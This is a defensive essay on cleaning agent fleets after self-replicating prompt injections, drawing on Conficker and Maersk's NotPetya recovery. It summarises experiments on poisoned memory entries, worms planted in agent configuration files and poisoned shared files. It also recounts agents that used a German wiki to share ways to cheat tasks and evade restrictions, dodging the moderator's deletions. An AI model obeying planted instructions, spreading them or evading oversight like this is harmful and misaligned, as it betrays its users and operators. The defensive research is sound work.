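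Conficker survived the AutoRun change because it could still spread through passwords and, on some machines, the flaw. In the last quarter of 2011, Microsoft's products found it infecting or attacking 1.7 million computers, about 100,000 more than in the quarter before. eWeek's *Microsoft Says Worm Infections Declining, but Web Attacks Rising* later reported that average infections by Conficker and the Autorun worm were more than a third lower in late 2012 than in 2011. A 2013 article carried by the security site Vulners attributed the decline to better password habits as well as the AutoRun change.

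The update came 22 months after Microsoft first announced the new behaviour, mainly because AutoRun was working as intended. Companies sold USB drives that relied on it to install their software, and Shostack writes that Microsoft didn't want to shut off a useful feature without consulting them. After the update, some drives stopped offering to install their programs, and Microsoft supplied a tool for customers who wanted the old behaviour back.

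### Writable and trusted

The AutoRun update stopped Windows from running what Conficker had written to USB drives, but it didn't clean the drives or stop the worm from writing to them. Windows still started programs from CDs after the update, though the worm couldn't write to finished CDs. Shostack had seen no malware that used CDs this way, and thought any that appeared would spread less widely because people burned CDs less often than they plugged in USB drives.

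A carrier could therefore reinfect machines only if infected hosts could write to it and clean hosts trusted its contents. Removing either condition was enough to stop reinfection through that carrier. A shared folder with a guessable password met both conditions, as did a backup system that accepted files from infected servers and copied them to clean ones.

Cleaning the hosts reduces the number of infected machines for a while, but it leaves the carrier writable and trusted. Unless that changes, the cleanup lasts only if it reaches every infected machine and drive before any of them can pass the worm on. Ealing Council checked about 1,800 PCs, and one infected PC was enough to shut its network down again.

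## How an infection returns to cleaned agents

Windows users could manage without AutoRun, so Microsoft was able to stop Windows from automatically running programs on USB drives. Nobody can restrict an agent's memory in quite the same way, because it is useful only if agents can write to it and rely on what they read there. To keep cleaned agents from being reinfected, an operator has to check everywhere a malicious instruction could have survived: the shared store, private notes, configuration files, documents that agents pass on, and sessions that are still running.

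Three experiments from 2026 show how infections last and spread in most of these places. None of them tested whether an infection comes back after an agent is cleaned, so the case for reinfection is partly inference.

### The shared store

The shared store resembles the network shares that Conficker copied itself into. Conficker ran its copy on the new machine immediately, but a poisoned entry does nothing until the software retrieves it for a similar request.

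Suppose the software gives the agent the five entries closest to its current task. An entry about refunding a supplier for damaged goods might rank fortieth when an agent writes an ordinary invoice and first when an agent finally handles a refund, perhaps weeks after the cleanup. Until then, the entry won't appear in any record of retrieved entries, so an operator who searches only those records will miss it.

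Deleting some poisoned entries can also bring others into use. When the operator deletes an entry that the software would have retrieved, the next one in the ranking moves into the context. *Zombie Agents* describes an experiment that gave agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash a database of 3,000 memories and 300 tasks that led them to an attacker's web page, followed by 20 unrelated tasks. The attack surrounded its instruction with sentences on many common topics, so that some copy would be close to almost any request. The database ended up with about 240 copies, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. When the software retrieved 50 entries for a task, about 23 of them were malicious. An operator who deleted only those 23 would leave more than 200 others, and the software would probably retrieve some of them instead.

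Three hundred visits to a malicious page is a lot of exposure, and there were more visits than copies. The number of copies therefore probably reflects repeated exposure more than a single entry multiplying.

### Private notes and summaries

An agent's private notes, like the scheduled job that Conficker left behind, sit on the host itself and can survive a cleanup of everything around it. But the job was in a known folder, whereas an agent writes its notes in its own words, so an exact search can miss the infection's instruction. The agent may even split the instruction between two notes, with "use the extended distribution list for invoices" in one and the list itself in the other. Someone who reads only one of them might see nothing wrong.

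Rewording can also weaken the instruction. In *Zombie Agents*, when memory kept the raw record of past sessions, agents carried out the attacker's command in about 77% of later tasks. When the software condensed those sessions into reflections or general lessons, the figure fell to between about 3% and 15%. The lower rate may make the infection harder to notice. An agent in the example fleet does 50 tasks a day, so if it loaded the instruction every time and obeyed in 3% of cases, it would still carry out the attacker's command once or twice a day.

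Some agents keep only their most recent text and discard the oldest. Ordinary injections disappeared once newer text had filled the context window, but an operator could not wait out the attack built for this kind of memory, which was still present in every round. It sent the agent back to the attacker's web page before each action, and each visit put a fresh copy into the window. The operator didn't own the page and couldn't clean it, but could still block it, as the Conficker Working Group did with the worm's domains.

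The experiment followed single agents and cleaned none of them. It is evidence that an infection persists in one agent's memory, but it didn't test whether infections spread between agents.

### Configuration files

Many agents load a few text files at every start that set out their role, rules and first steps. These files are the closest match to Conficker's scheduled job, since the agent loads them whatever its task. An administrator could delete that job and lose nothing, but an agent needs these files, so the operator has to find and remove the bad lines or restore an older copy.

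Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, built a worm that is stored in an agent's configuration file. They tested it on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform with more than 40,000 active installations. An infected agent persuades another agent to add the worm's text to its own configuration file. The text then makes the new host perform a harmful action each time it starts and pass the text on when it talks in a shared channel. The text could arrive through a web page, a direct message, or a skill, which is an add-on package from a public marketplace.

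The team tested each combination of these three entry routes, three harmful actions and five models 50 times, for a total of 2,250 trials. They counted a trial as a success only if the text got into the file, the harmful action ran after a restart, and the agent then included the text in its reply to a routine message. The attack succeeded in 63% of trials, ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5. Skills were the most effective entry route, at 82%.

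In a separate test, the researchers restarted 90 infected agents five times each. The text was still in all 90 configuration files afterward, and the agents performed the harmful action after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on how the text had reached them.

The third result, which matters most for a cleanup, is that blocking every command the attack needed stopped all the harmful actions but not the spread. The text still got into the configuration file in 75% of trials, and agents still passed it on in 70%. An operator who checked only for harmful actions would have declared these agents clean and let them go on infecting others. The researchers did stop the worm with a sandbox, an isolated environment that discarded the agent's changes to its files when the session ended. None of the 82 public OpenClaw configuration files they analyzed had the sandbox turned on.

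Restoring the configuration file may not be enough either, because another agent can recommend the malicious skill again if it is still on the marketplace. Repeated attempts also helped the worm, much as trying many passwords helped Conficker. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the first attempt succeeded in 54% of trials, and allowing up to three attempts raised this to 78%. A cleaned agent that returns to a channel full of infected agents will probably face more than three attempts.

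The agents ran in an isolated network without the people and ordinary traffic of a real channel, and Zhang and colleagues expect the worm to spread more slowly in practice. They also reset the whole environment before each trial to keep the trials independent, so no agent was exposed to the worm again after a cleanup.

### Documents that agents pass on

Like the USB sticks that spread Conficker, a poisoned document moves between hosts that have no other connection and can turn up again long after the cleanup. With AutoRun off, people could still open the files on a drive without starting the worm. This fix doesn't carry over to agents, because an agent has to read a document to work with it, and reading is how it gets infected.

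*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested this route in 36 simulated groups of 3 to 12 people. Each person had an assistant with a private memory. The assistants had no shared storage and couldn't message each other, so they could affect one another only through files their users exchanged. One file contained an attack text, which instructed the assistant to remember a goal chosen by the attacker and to copy the text into files it wrote later. The goals ranged from a harmless preference for a brand of drink to repeatedly running the attacker's software.

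| Model | Assistants that took up the goal | Chance of taking it up after reading a poisoned file |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% |

Even the most resistant of the four models usually became infected when it read a poisoned file. The main limit on spread was how often clean assistants read one. Depending on the model, 18% to 55% of the files they read were poisoned.

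The experiment also included larger simulations, with 30 assistants and up to 60 time steps. In one of them, a single file infected 14 readers over 41 steps, and those readers infected others. Another chain of infections paused for more than 20 steps, then resumed because the poisoned files were still in circulation. An operator who saw 20 steps without a new infection might well have declared the infection over.

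According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, resetting an assistant's memory doesn't end an outbreak, because the next infected file can reinfect it. No run tested this by resetting a memory, but the inference is reasonable because old files kept infecting assistants that had never encountered the attack, and an assistant with a freshly emptied memory is in much the same position. The operator therefore has to find the infected files as well. A few files probably cause far more infections than the rest, because the most infectious 20% of infected assistants caused 69% of the transmissions, while about half infected no others. The files that the most people read are a sensible place to start.

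Infected assistants sent each new file to the attacker's server, which inserted an intact copy of the attack text and so repaired any damage from rewording. Blocking outgoing connections to unknown servers would stop that. In a test without the server, on a smaller DeepSeek model, the complete instructions reached only 21% of assistants. The attack texts were also laborious to develop. The one for GPT-5.6 Luna needed 4,002 test jobs, and the researchers gave up on Grok 4.6 because of the cost. They didn't try the strongest models available, and they warn against treating an unsuccessful search as proof that a model is immune.

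### Sessions still running

A live session holds both the infection and the permissions to spread it, a little like a Conficker-infected machine with an administrator logged on. Unlike an infected Windows machine, the session permanently loses its copy of the infection when it ends under a write freeze.

Finding every session is the hard part. An agent that asked for a manager's approval on Thursday morning may be paused with the poisoned entry in its context, then resume on Monday when the manager approves the request. Other agents are designed to run continuously, and the summaries that replace their full contexts can preserve the instruction in different words.

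### How many agents stay infected

Some simple arithmetic shows why these reservoirs matter more than the speed of cleaning. Suppose that in the example fleet each of an agent's 50 daily tasks has a 2% chance of retrieving a poisoned entry, and that an agent that retrieves one has a 10% chance of obeying it and becoming infected. The rate of reinfection for each clean agent is then

h = 50 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.1 per day

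Suppose also that the operator cleans infected agents at a rate c of 0.5 per day, so that an agent stays infected for two days on average. (This c has nothing to do with the context cₜ in the earlier notation.) If y is the infected share of the fleet, new infections occur at the rate h(1 − y) and cleanings at the rate cy. The share stops changing when the two are equal:

h(1 − y) = cy, so y = h / (h + c)

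That gives 0.1 / 0.6, or about 17%, which is about 7 of the 40 agents. The result is the same whether the fleet starts with one infected agent or all 40. The table compares the operator's options.

| Measure | h per day | c per day | Infected share | Agents out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep cleaning at the present rate | 0.1 | 0.5 | 17% | 7 |
| Clean twice as fast | 0.1 | 1 | 9% | 4 |
| Remove nine tenths of the poison | 0.01 | 0.5 | 2% | 1 |
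| Remove all of it | 0 | 0.5 | 0% | 0 |

Faster cleaning reduces the number of infected agents but never gets it to zero, and it doesn't reduce the number of cleanups. At the present speed, the operator cleans about 3.3 agents a day indefinitely. Doubling the speed raises that to about 3.6, because more of the fleet is clean and can be reinfected. A steady number of cleanups from week to week is therefore good evidence that a reservoir remains.

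Once the operator has removed all the poison, the remaining infections disappear at the rate of cleaning. The average number of infected agents falls from seven to below one in about four days. This assumes that infected agents can't write to the store in the meantime. If they could, they would restore the poison and h would rise again.

The calculation also assumes that all agents are alike, all tasks carry the same risk, and cleaning always works. It assumes that an agent becomes infected the first time it obeys a poisoned entry, and that the amount of poison the agents meet stays the same however many of them are infected. Real tasks would be much less even. An entry about refunds might cause no reinfections for a month and then several in a day, although the average for the period could be the same.

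The percentages are illustrative, and published experiments suggest they may be too low. If agents obey a quarter of the time, roughly as in the tests by Yang and colleagues, 13 of the 40 are infected at any time. The figures in *Share-Borne AI Virus* are higher still. Multiplying its lowest chance of meeting a poisoned file by its lowest chance of infection gives 0.12 for each file read, and multiplying the highest chances gives 0.55. An agent that read only one shared file a day would then face a higher h than in the example, and between 20% and 52% of the fleet would be infected. However, those rates come from carefully tuned attacks in the middle of an outbreak, and an operator who had removed most of the poisoned files would see lower rates.

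The result depends most on the assumption that the amount of poison stays constant. That assumption fits a store full of old entries that nobody is adding to. If agents instead catch the infection only from other infected agents, cleaning agents also reduces the source of infection, and fast enough cleaning can end the outbreak without a purge. Zhang and colleagues calculated such a case for 40,000 agents, each in contact with five others per cycle of interaction. Cleaning 5% of the infected agents in each cycle left 95% to 97% of all agents infected, and cleaning half of them left 37% to 58% infected. When each agent had only one contact per cycle, cleaning half was enough to end the infection.

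A real fleet probably has both kinds of spread. The operator can reduce the second kind by keeping agents apart, but this won't help with an entry already in the store.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

No public report up to early December 2026 seems to describe a self-copying instruction that spread among deployed agents, or the cleanup of one. In August, Miessler still described such an attack as something that could happen in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*.

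Some elements of this kind of infection already exist. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its internal testing system had found self-replicating prompt injections, which agents copied into their own emails and files. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw no effect outside simulated tools. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, researchers counted 506 posts in 72 hours that contained injections aimed at AI readers, according to *Share-Borne AI Virus*. The count doesn't show how many agents obeyed the posts or repeated them. In October, *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described agents that ran malware because of an AGENTS.md file, the configuration file that AgentWorm alters. Those agents got the malware from a file rather than from other agents.

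The closest case to a field cleanup had no attacker. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents began using DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, as a message board. They made more than 15,000 edits, in which they shared ways to cheat on tasks and get around OpenAI's restrictions (Seetharaman and Satter, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*). In effect, they used someone else's website as a shared memory store. The agents were models in training, not a released product, and were working on some kind of web research test (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*).

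The wiki's moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and, according to Business Today (2026), spent tens of hours over six weeks of evenings deleting pages one by one. On 19 June an agent worked out that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and posted the name of a backup page, which began with "ZZZ". The moderator had no power to end the agents' sessions and was deleting entries while the agents could still write. Deleting entries before stopping the agents from writing is the order that failed in the example fleet.

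The agents kept the messages going because the messages helped with their tasks, not because anyone had planted an instruction on the wiki that made agents copy it. This wasn't an infection, so it can't be used to estimate a reinfection rate. But the agents adapted to the cleanup while it was going on, which suggests a problem that Conficker's cleaners didn't have. Conficker changed its methods only when its makers released a new version.

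Cleaning DseWiki also wouldn't have removed everything the agents had written. Reuters later reported that they had used at least ten more sites, and one of the researchers who found the posts told Fortune (2026) of signs of activity before and after the period first reported. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after the first news report. Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, told Reuters that the company had not contacted him.

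## How Maersk rebuilt from one surviving server

After stopping an infection and preventing reinfection, an operator still needs something clean to rebuild from. Maersk had very little when NotPetya struck on 27 June 2017, and it recovered the core of its network from the one domain controller that happened to be off at the time.

### From one computer to 62,000

Many companies that do business in Ukraine file their taxes with M.E.Doc, an accounting program from a small family firm in Kyiv. The attackers took over the program's update server and used it to deliver their own code. Andy Greenberg, who investigated the attack for Wired in 2018, told the podcast host Rhysider that he knew of one Maersk computer with the program, in an office in Odesa. That was enough to infect the whole company. Maersk's *Interim report Q2 2017* (2017) confirms that the malware came in through Ukrainian tax software.

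The infected update arrived several days before anyone noticed. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), a reconstruction from public sources, dates it to 22 June. The update contained a backdoor, a hidden way for the attackers to run commands. In Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk's tech chief* (2019), Adam Banks, then Maersk's technology chief, says the server was due to move to the cloud, and on 26 June a domain administrator logged on, took a full inventory and logged off. Windows can keep in memory the credentials of people who have logged on, and NotPetya collected the administrator's. Conficker had exploited administrators in much the same way, except that they had logged on to fix a known infection.

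With those credentials, the worm infected 55,000 PCs and 7,000 servers in seven minutes. By then, Banks said, it had basically run out of machines to infect. Maersk had installed the patch for EternalBlue, the Windows exploit that NotPetya also used, but the patch couldn't stop a worm that logged in as an administrator. Banks guessed that without permanent administrator rights, the company would have lost only 400 to 500 machines.

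NotPetya encrypted the infected machines in about an hour. The shutdown Banks ordered for the entire network took six to eight hours, according to his account in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025). The introduction to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec19 Interview* (2019), which draws on Wired, gives more than two hours. By either account, the worm finished long before the shutdown did. Of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office, eight still worked. Microsoft's advice for Conficker, to stop the spread before cleaning, helps only if people can act faster than the worm.

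### 150 replicas and no backup

Maersk set up a recovery centre in Maidenhead, west of London, and flew in IT staff from around the world. They soon found three- to seven-day-old backups of almost all the company's individual servers, according to the passage of Greenberg's article that Bekker quotes. But they couldn't find a backup of the domain controllers.

The other backups were of limited use without the directory, because a restored Windows server depends on it to check logins. The staff could recover a booking system's data and still be unable to get the system working.

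Maersk had relied on replication among its 150 or so controllers. If a disk failed in Rotterdam, another controller would take over, and a replacement could copy the directory from any controller that still worked. This protects well against faults that affect one machine at a time.

Replication between domain controllers is poor protection against anything that affects them all. Replication can itself spread damage, but as far as the published accounts show, Maersk lost its directory because NotPetya reached the controllers directly and wiped them. The worm could do this because they were all online Windows machines on a network where it had an administrator's credentials.

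A little arithmetic shows why more replicas would not have helped. Suppose each controller has a chance p of failing on a given day for reasons of its own, and there is a chance q of a single event that destroys all of them. With n controllers, the chance of losing the whole directory that day is

q + (1 − q)pⁿ

If p is 1%, three controllers bring pⁿ down to one in a million, and 150 make it too small to matter. But adding controllers doesn't change q. To reduce q, the company needs a copy that the event can't reach.

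BTW Media's *The day global shipping lost its digital memory* distinguishes replication, which lets another live machine take over, from backup, which lets an organization return to a known good state when it can no longer trust any live machine. Maersk had planned for replacing one live machine with another, but after NotPetya it needed a known good state to return to.

### The server in West Africa

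The staff in Maidenhead phoned hundreds of administrators at data centres around the world, looking for a domain controller that had survived. In Greenberg's account, they found only one, in Ghana, which had stayed disconnected since a power cut.

The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data to England, so the staff there prepared to fly to London with it, but none of them had the right visa. Instead, someone from Ghana flew to Nigeria and handed the data to a colleague from London, who carried it back and drove it to Maidenhead.

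Maersk's own executives place the server in Nigeria. Banks said in 2025 that a 48-hour power cut had taken down a server in Lagos, and that Maersk used its company jet to collect the hard drive and the local administrator who had removed it. Andy Powell, Maersk's head of information security, also named Lagos in a 2019 talk. According to The Daily Swig, Powell said the server had a first-class seat on the next flight out, beside the person looking after it.

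The handover in Nigeria might explain why the executives remembered Lagos, but none of the accounts confirms this. The accounts do agree that a power cut had kept one controller offline and that someone carried its data out of West Africa by hand. Gavin Ashton and Bharat Halai, who worked on identity and access management at Maersk, told their story on the podcast The Ransomware Files, whose description also mentions a sole surviving copy.

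The power cut had in effect turned the replica into a snapshot, because the copy stopped updating. If Banks's figure of 48 hours is right, the copy was at most about two days out of date when NotPetya struck, so Maersk lost very little by using it.

How lucky was this? Suppose each of 150 controllers is offline for a fraction d of the time, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one is offline at a given moment is

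1 − (1 − d)¹⁵⁰

If each controller is down for about nine hours a year (d = 0.1%), the chance is 14%. At three or four days a year (d = 1%), it rises to 78%. These rates are illustrative, but they imply that a company with more reliable electricity would have been less likely to have a survivor. The controller also had to stay off during the attack, because the worm could have wiped it too if the power had returned and the machine had reconnected.

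Accounts differ on whether Maersk could have recovered without that copy. An IT staff member told Greenberg of thinking that if they couldn't recover the domain controllers, they couldn't recover anything. Banks estimated that the drive saved as much as four weeks, which implies that Maersk could have built a new directory from scratch, though very slowly. Banks had the better view of the whole recovery, but he was estimating something that never happened.

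### What NotPetya couldn't infect

Maersk had more left than the directory. NotPetya was a Windows program, and Banks said that the company's Linux systems, mainframes and storage network escaped infection. The backups were therefore still available, but the index of their contents had been on an infected server and was lost.

This part of the recovery depended less on luck. The storage network kept working throughout the attack because the worm couldn't run on it. Maersk would have been much worse off if its backups had depended on Windows servers that accepted the same administrator's password.

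Accounts of the backups don't fully agree. Rhysider says that NotPetya wiped all the backups and the disaster recovery centres because the network synchronized with them. That is hard to reconcile with Banks's account or the passage from Greenberg's article. Most likely, the worm destroyed the backups that were running as live Windows systems, and copies on other storage survived.

### Why Maersk didn't decrypt its machines

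Banks telephoned Microsoft's chief executive on the day of the NotPetya attack. Microsoft later found a way to break the encryption, but each infected machine had to be unlocked separately.

Rhysider reports that one key took 22,000 hours of computing time. For 49,000 PCs, that comes to just over a billion hours. If those are hours on one processor, 100,000 processors running day and night would have needed about 15 months. Maersk would then still have had to check tens of thousands of machines for tampering, secure them and reconfigure them.

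Banks decided to rebuild rather than wait for the antivirus companies to find a way to remove the malware. He believed this saved eight to ten days. Rebuilding also meant that nobody had to prove an old machine was clean. Reinstallation had the same advantage in the Conficker cleanup, although a reinstalled machine could be reinfected if the network it rejoined was not clean.

### Nine days, ten days and three months

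The team began by creating a new version of the company's Windows setup, which they made as secure as they could. They planned to send it to offices on USB sticks, but shops didn't stock nearly enough of them. Microsoft, IBM and the consultancy Deloitte sent the files over their own networks to their local offices, which copied them onto sticks. Maersk trained sales and support staff to set up PCs so that its technicians could work on the servers.

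The team also had to keep NotPetya from wiping the new machines. Deloitte says it took the malware apart to learn how to prevent reinfection, and that a joint team checked the security of every new server build. None of the accounts mentions a rebuilt machine being reinfected.

The often repeated claim that Maersk rebuilt everything in ten days comes from its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, who spoke at Davos in January 2018. Shepherd's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack* quotes his figures of 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications. Powell's figure of nine days covers only the restoration of Active Directory. In Banks's more detailed timeline, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC* (2019), Maersk retrieved the directory copy in the first three days and rebuilt the directory between the fourth and ninth days. The table compares these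 accounts with the others.

| Time after the attack | What Maersk had restored | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 6 days | Key applications, which began to reopen | Company statement in Smith (2017), in *World's Biggest Shipper Back Online After Massive Cyberattack* |
| 9 days | Active Directory | Powell, in The Daily Swig; Banks, in Infosecurity Magazine |
| 10 days | 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs, 2,500 applications | Snabe, in Shepherd |
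| 13 days | Global applications and some business functions | Idaho National Laboratory |
| 4 weeks | All laptops | Banks, in Infosecurity Magazine |
| 5 weeks | Core IT, including more than 60,000 laptop builds | Deloitte |
| 3 months | The whole business | Banks, in Infosecurity Magazine |

If Banks's timeline is right, Snabe's figure of ten days is wrong for the PCs. Banks counted 2,000 new laptops by the ninth day, which would leave 43,000 PCs for the tenth. The figure is doubtful for the servers too, since Deloitte says the team checking all new server builds got through just over 1,200 in ten days. Snabe may have combined the total size of the job with the time it took to get the most important systems working.

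If the six-day figure is right, applications reopened before the directory was complete. Perhaps the staff restored the directory in stages, or started with applications that needed little of it. Smith opens by reporting that all systems were back, but the company's statement mentions only key applications.

The size of the damage is also uncertain. In 2019, Banks said that NotPetya had infected 7,000 servers, and immediately afterwards that it had destroyed 49,000 laptops and about 3,500 of 6,200 servers. In 2025, he put the company's total at 16,500 servers. The figures may cover different kinds of server or different parts of the group.

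### What the attack cost

Maersk's *Annual Magazine 2017/18* (2018) gives the company's own estimate, now the usual figure, that the attack reduced profits by $250 million to $300 million, nearly all of it in the container line in the third quarter. In 2019 Banks gave a figure of $350 million, which Computer Weekly describes as lost revenue and Idaho National Laboratory says included $30 million for the recovery. By 2025 Banks was putting the cost of the attack and recovery at $700 million, not counting lost revenue.

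The last figure is hard to reconcile with the others. Maersk's own figure is the safest to use, because the company gave it to shareholders within a year of the attack, but it leaves out the losses of customers, truckers and everyone else who depended on the ships. If the $30 million figure is right, rebuilding the network was a small part of Maersk's loss, and most of the rest was business it couldn't do without computers. Powell said that taking nine days to recover the directory was "not good enough" and thought a company should aim for 24 hours.

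### Backups within reach of the worm

Conficker destroyed backups on a much smaller scale. Windows can save restore points, which are copies of its system files and settings that let a user return the machine to an earlier date and possibly undo an infection. Sophos' *Downadup Conficker Worm Removal* lists deleting existing restore points among the worm's actions after installation.

The worm could delete the restore points because they were on the machine it had infected and it had the rights to do so. Even an intact restore point would have had limited value, because returning to a date before the patch might have removed the worm's files but could also have reopened the flaw that let it in.

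Conficker's victims and Maersk both had copies, but the malware could reach them with the same rights it used for everything else. Banks drew this conclusion about the industry's move from tape to online backup, and argued that a company should assume malware will hit any backup attached to its network along with the rest. His remedy was to disconnect backups in a weekly rotation, though the newest safe copy may then be a week old, much older than the one Maersk got by luck. He added that nobody had yet solved the problem of reconnecting cloud backups safely, although disconnecting them was relatively easy.

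### A worm with a known date

Maersk is one case, and the evidence comes mostly from people who were involved. Banks and Powell were speaking at conferences, Deloitte was advertising its services, and Greenberg relied on interviews. BTW Media points out that Maersk's filings lack the technical detail to show exactly how the worm spread or which safeguards failed.

Maersk's case shows that a company can lose every online replica at once, though not how often that happens or how companies fare when no copy survives. Other NotPetya victims might have provided a comparison, but Powell said that a number of large international companies had been less open about what happened to them.

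Maersk also had the advantage that NotPetya's damage was immediately visible. The malware put a ransom note on the screens of the machines it encrypted, so everyone knew within hours when the destruction had begun. A controller that had been off since before that morning could not have been wiped, so the staff did not need to check the directory entry by entry to find out whether it was usable.

However, the backdoor had arrived on 22 June, five days before the attack became visible. The server backups were three to seven days old, so they dated from roughly 20 to 24 June. A 20 June backup of the Odesa server would have been clean, but a 24 June backup would have restored the backdoor. Idaho National Laboratory warns that backups made after malware has altered a system will impair the recovery. The backdoor's earlier arrival probably made little difference at Maersk, because the worm doesn't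 seem to have spread beyond that one server before 27 June. If it had spread undetected for a month, all of those backups could have contained it.

Nothing signals when a poisoned entry gets into an agent's memory, so the operator has to work out when that happened before trusting any snapshot.

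## Rebuilding a shared memory store from a trusted copy

Maersk could wipe an infected PC because clean copies of its programs existed elsewhere, and restoring data files such as spreadsheets doesn't normally reinfect a machine. An operator can likewise redeploy an agent's model, code and tools quickly. The agent's memory is the hardest part to replace, because it may have taken months to build up. It is also the part most likely to carry the infection, because the model may treat any entry in it as an instruction.

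A Windows directory poses a similar problem because every machine on the network acts on its data, and one false record can make an attacker an administrator. Microsoft publishes a procedure for rebuilding a directory that its owners no longer trust, and most of its steps have a counterpart for agents.

### Microsoft's procedure for a damaged directory

Microsoft's *Recovering Your Active Directory Forest* covers the failure of a whole forest, which is Microsoft's term for an organization's complete directory. A forest has one or more domains, each with its own controllers. In simplified form, administrators take these steps:

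1. Shut down every controller that accepts changes. If one stays online, it can copy the damage into the recovered directory.

2. Restore one controller in each domain from a trusted backup, with its network cable unplugged, and check the data. If the data is damaged, try a different backup.

3. Delete the restored directory's records of all the other controllers, so that it no longer treats them as partners.

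4. Reset the master credentials. After an attack these include every administrator's password. They also include the password of krbtgt, the account Windows uses to sign the tickets that prove a user has logged in. Administrators reset that one twice, because Windows remembers the last two passwords and a single reset would leave the old one on the list.

5. Remove the global catalog, an index with partial copies of the records from every domain, and build it again later from the restored controllers.

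6. Connect the restored controllers to each other on an isolated network, test them, and then move them to the real one.

7. Make a new backup and create the remaining controllers from the restored ones. The other controllers' old backups are no longer usable.

8. Re-create the users and settings that the organization had added since the backup.

Microsoft tells administrators to restore only one of a domain's controllers from backup, even though an organization may have good backups of several and restoring them all would be faster. It calls this the most important part of the recovery, because that controller's database must be free of whatever caused the failure. Restoring each additional backup could bring the damage back. Microsoft also warns that changing the steps to save time can increase this risk.

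Windows attaches access rights to a user's account number, not to the name. A restored controller has no record of the numbers it issued after the backup, so it could give a new employee the number of someone hired since then, along with that person's access to files. To prevent this, administrators skip ahead by 100,000 numbers.

The older guide says little about attackers and refers readers elsewhere for advice on a hacked forest. A newer edition, Microsoft's *Active Directory Forest Recovery*, adds that administrators should replace service account passwords, and plan to reset every user's password if they suspect attackers have compromised user accounts.

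### The same steps for agents

Agent research offers little experience to draw on. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents with lasting memory and calls rollback the rarest capability in the life cycle of stored data. The six agencies' joint advice sets out no recovery steps, and CoSAI's procedure covers only individual records. The right-hand column below is therefore an inference from the Windows procedure.

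| Windows directory | Shared memory store |
|---|---|
| Shut down every controller that accepts changes | Keep the write freeze on and disconnect every agent, cache and replica that could write to the store |
| Restore one controller per domain, off the network | Restore one snapshot in a place that no agent can read |
| Delete the records of other controllers | Delete the old list of agents, jobs and replicas that may synchronize with the store |
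| Reset the master credentials | Replace every key that allows writing to the store |
| Skip ahead 100,000 account numbers | Give new entries numbers that no earlier entry has had |
| Remove the global catalog and rebuild it | Delete search indexes and saved summaries, and rebuild them from the restored entries |
| Create new controllers from the restored one | Start new agents with empty private memory and connect them to the restored store |
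| Re-create users added since the backup | Recover useful entries saved since the snapshot |

If agents refer to entries by number, reassigning those numbers during the rebuild can break the references. An agent's private note might say to follow entry 6012 when a supplier disputes an invoice. If the restored store gives that number to a new entry about office supplies, the agent will look up the wrong text.

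Starting every agent with empty private memory discards useful notes. An operator who also takes snapshots of private memory can restore those instead, if they were taken on the same night as the store's snapshot.

Microsoft's Windows recovery procedure lets read-only controllers keep running because other controllers don't copy changes from them. This doesn't carry over to a poisoned memory store, where a read-only replica is still dangerous because agents become infected by reading it. A read-only copy of the trusted snapshot is much safer, and it would let agents return to simple tasks while the operator works on the rest.

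### Deleted records that return

When an administrator deletes a record, Active Directory keeps a marker called a tombstone, which causes the other controllers to delete their copies too. The controllers discard the tombstone after a set period, 180 days by default on newer networks. A controller that has been offline for longer never receives it. When that controller reconnects, it still has the record, now called a lingering object, and no other controller has any trace of the deletion. Under some settings, changing the record makes the controller copy it back to all the others as if it were new.

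This is why Microsoft considers a backup valid only within the tombstone lifetime. The controller Maersk recovered from had been offline for about two days, well within that limit.

Lingering objects can also appear when administrators combine backups from different dates. If they restore one domain from Monday's backup and a global catalog in another domain from Thursday's, the catalog will list an account created on Wednesday, although the account's own domain has no record of it. Microsoft warns that a group that no longer exists could still appear among a user's access rights. It recommends discarding the catalog and building a new one.

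Old entries can remain in many places across a fleet of agents. Suppose the operator of the example fleet rolls the store back on day 30 to its state at the end of day 11, and one agent runs on a laptop that someone closed at the end of day 15. When the laptop opens on day 33, its synchronization software compares the laptop's copy with the store and finds 2,000 entries, from days 12 to 15, that the store lacks. The software can't distinguish an entry that the operator removed from one that never reached the store, so it uploads all 2,000.

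A list of deleted entries would stop exact copies, but not copies that an agent had reworded and saved as new entries. It would be safer to give the restored store a new generation number and reject writes from any software that still has the old one. The laptop then couldn't upload anything until someone had rebuilt it. Microsoft's resets and deleted controller records are similarly meant to keep the recovered controllers from exchanging data with an infected one that somebody forgot to switch off.

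Many memory systems mark outdated entries as invalid but keep the text, which is useful for audits but works only if the software respects the mark. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether five systems did so. They gave each one an outdated rule, such as one that allowed personal data to go to outside vendors, along with the stricter rule that had replaced it. Then they asked an agent an ordinary question on the subject.

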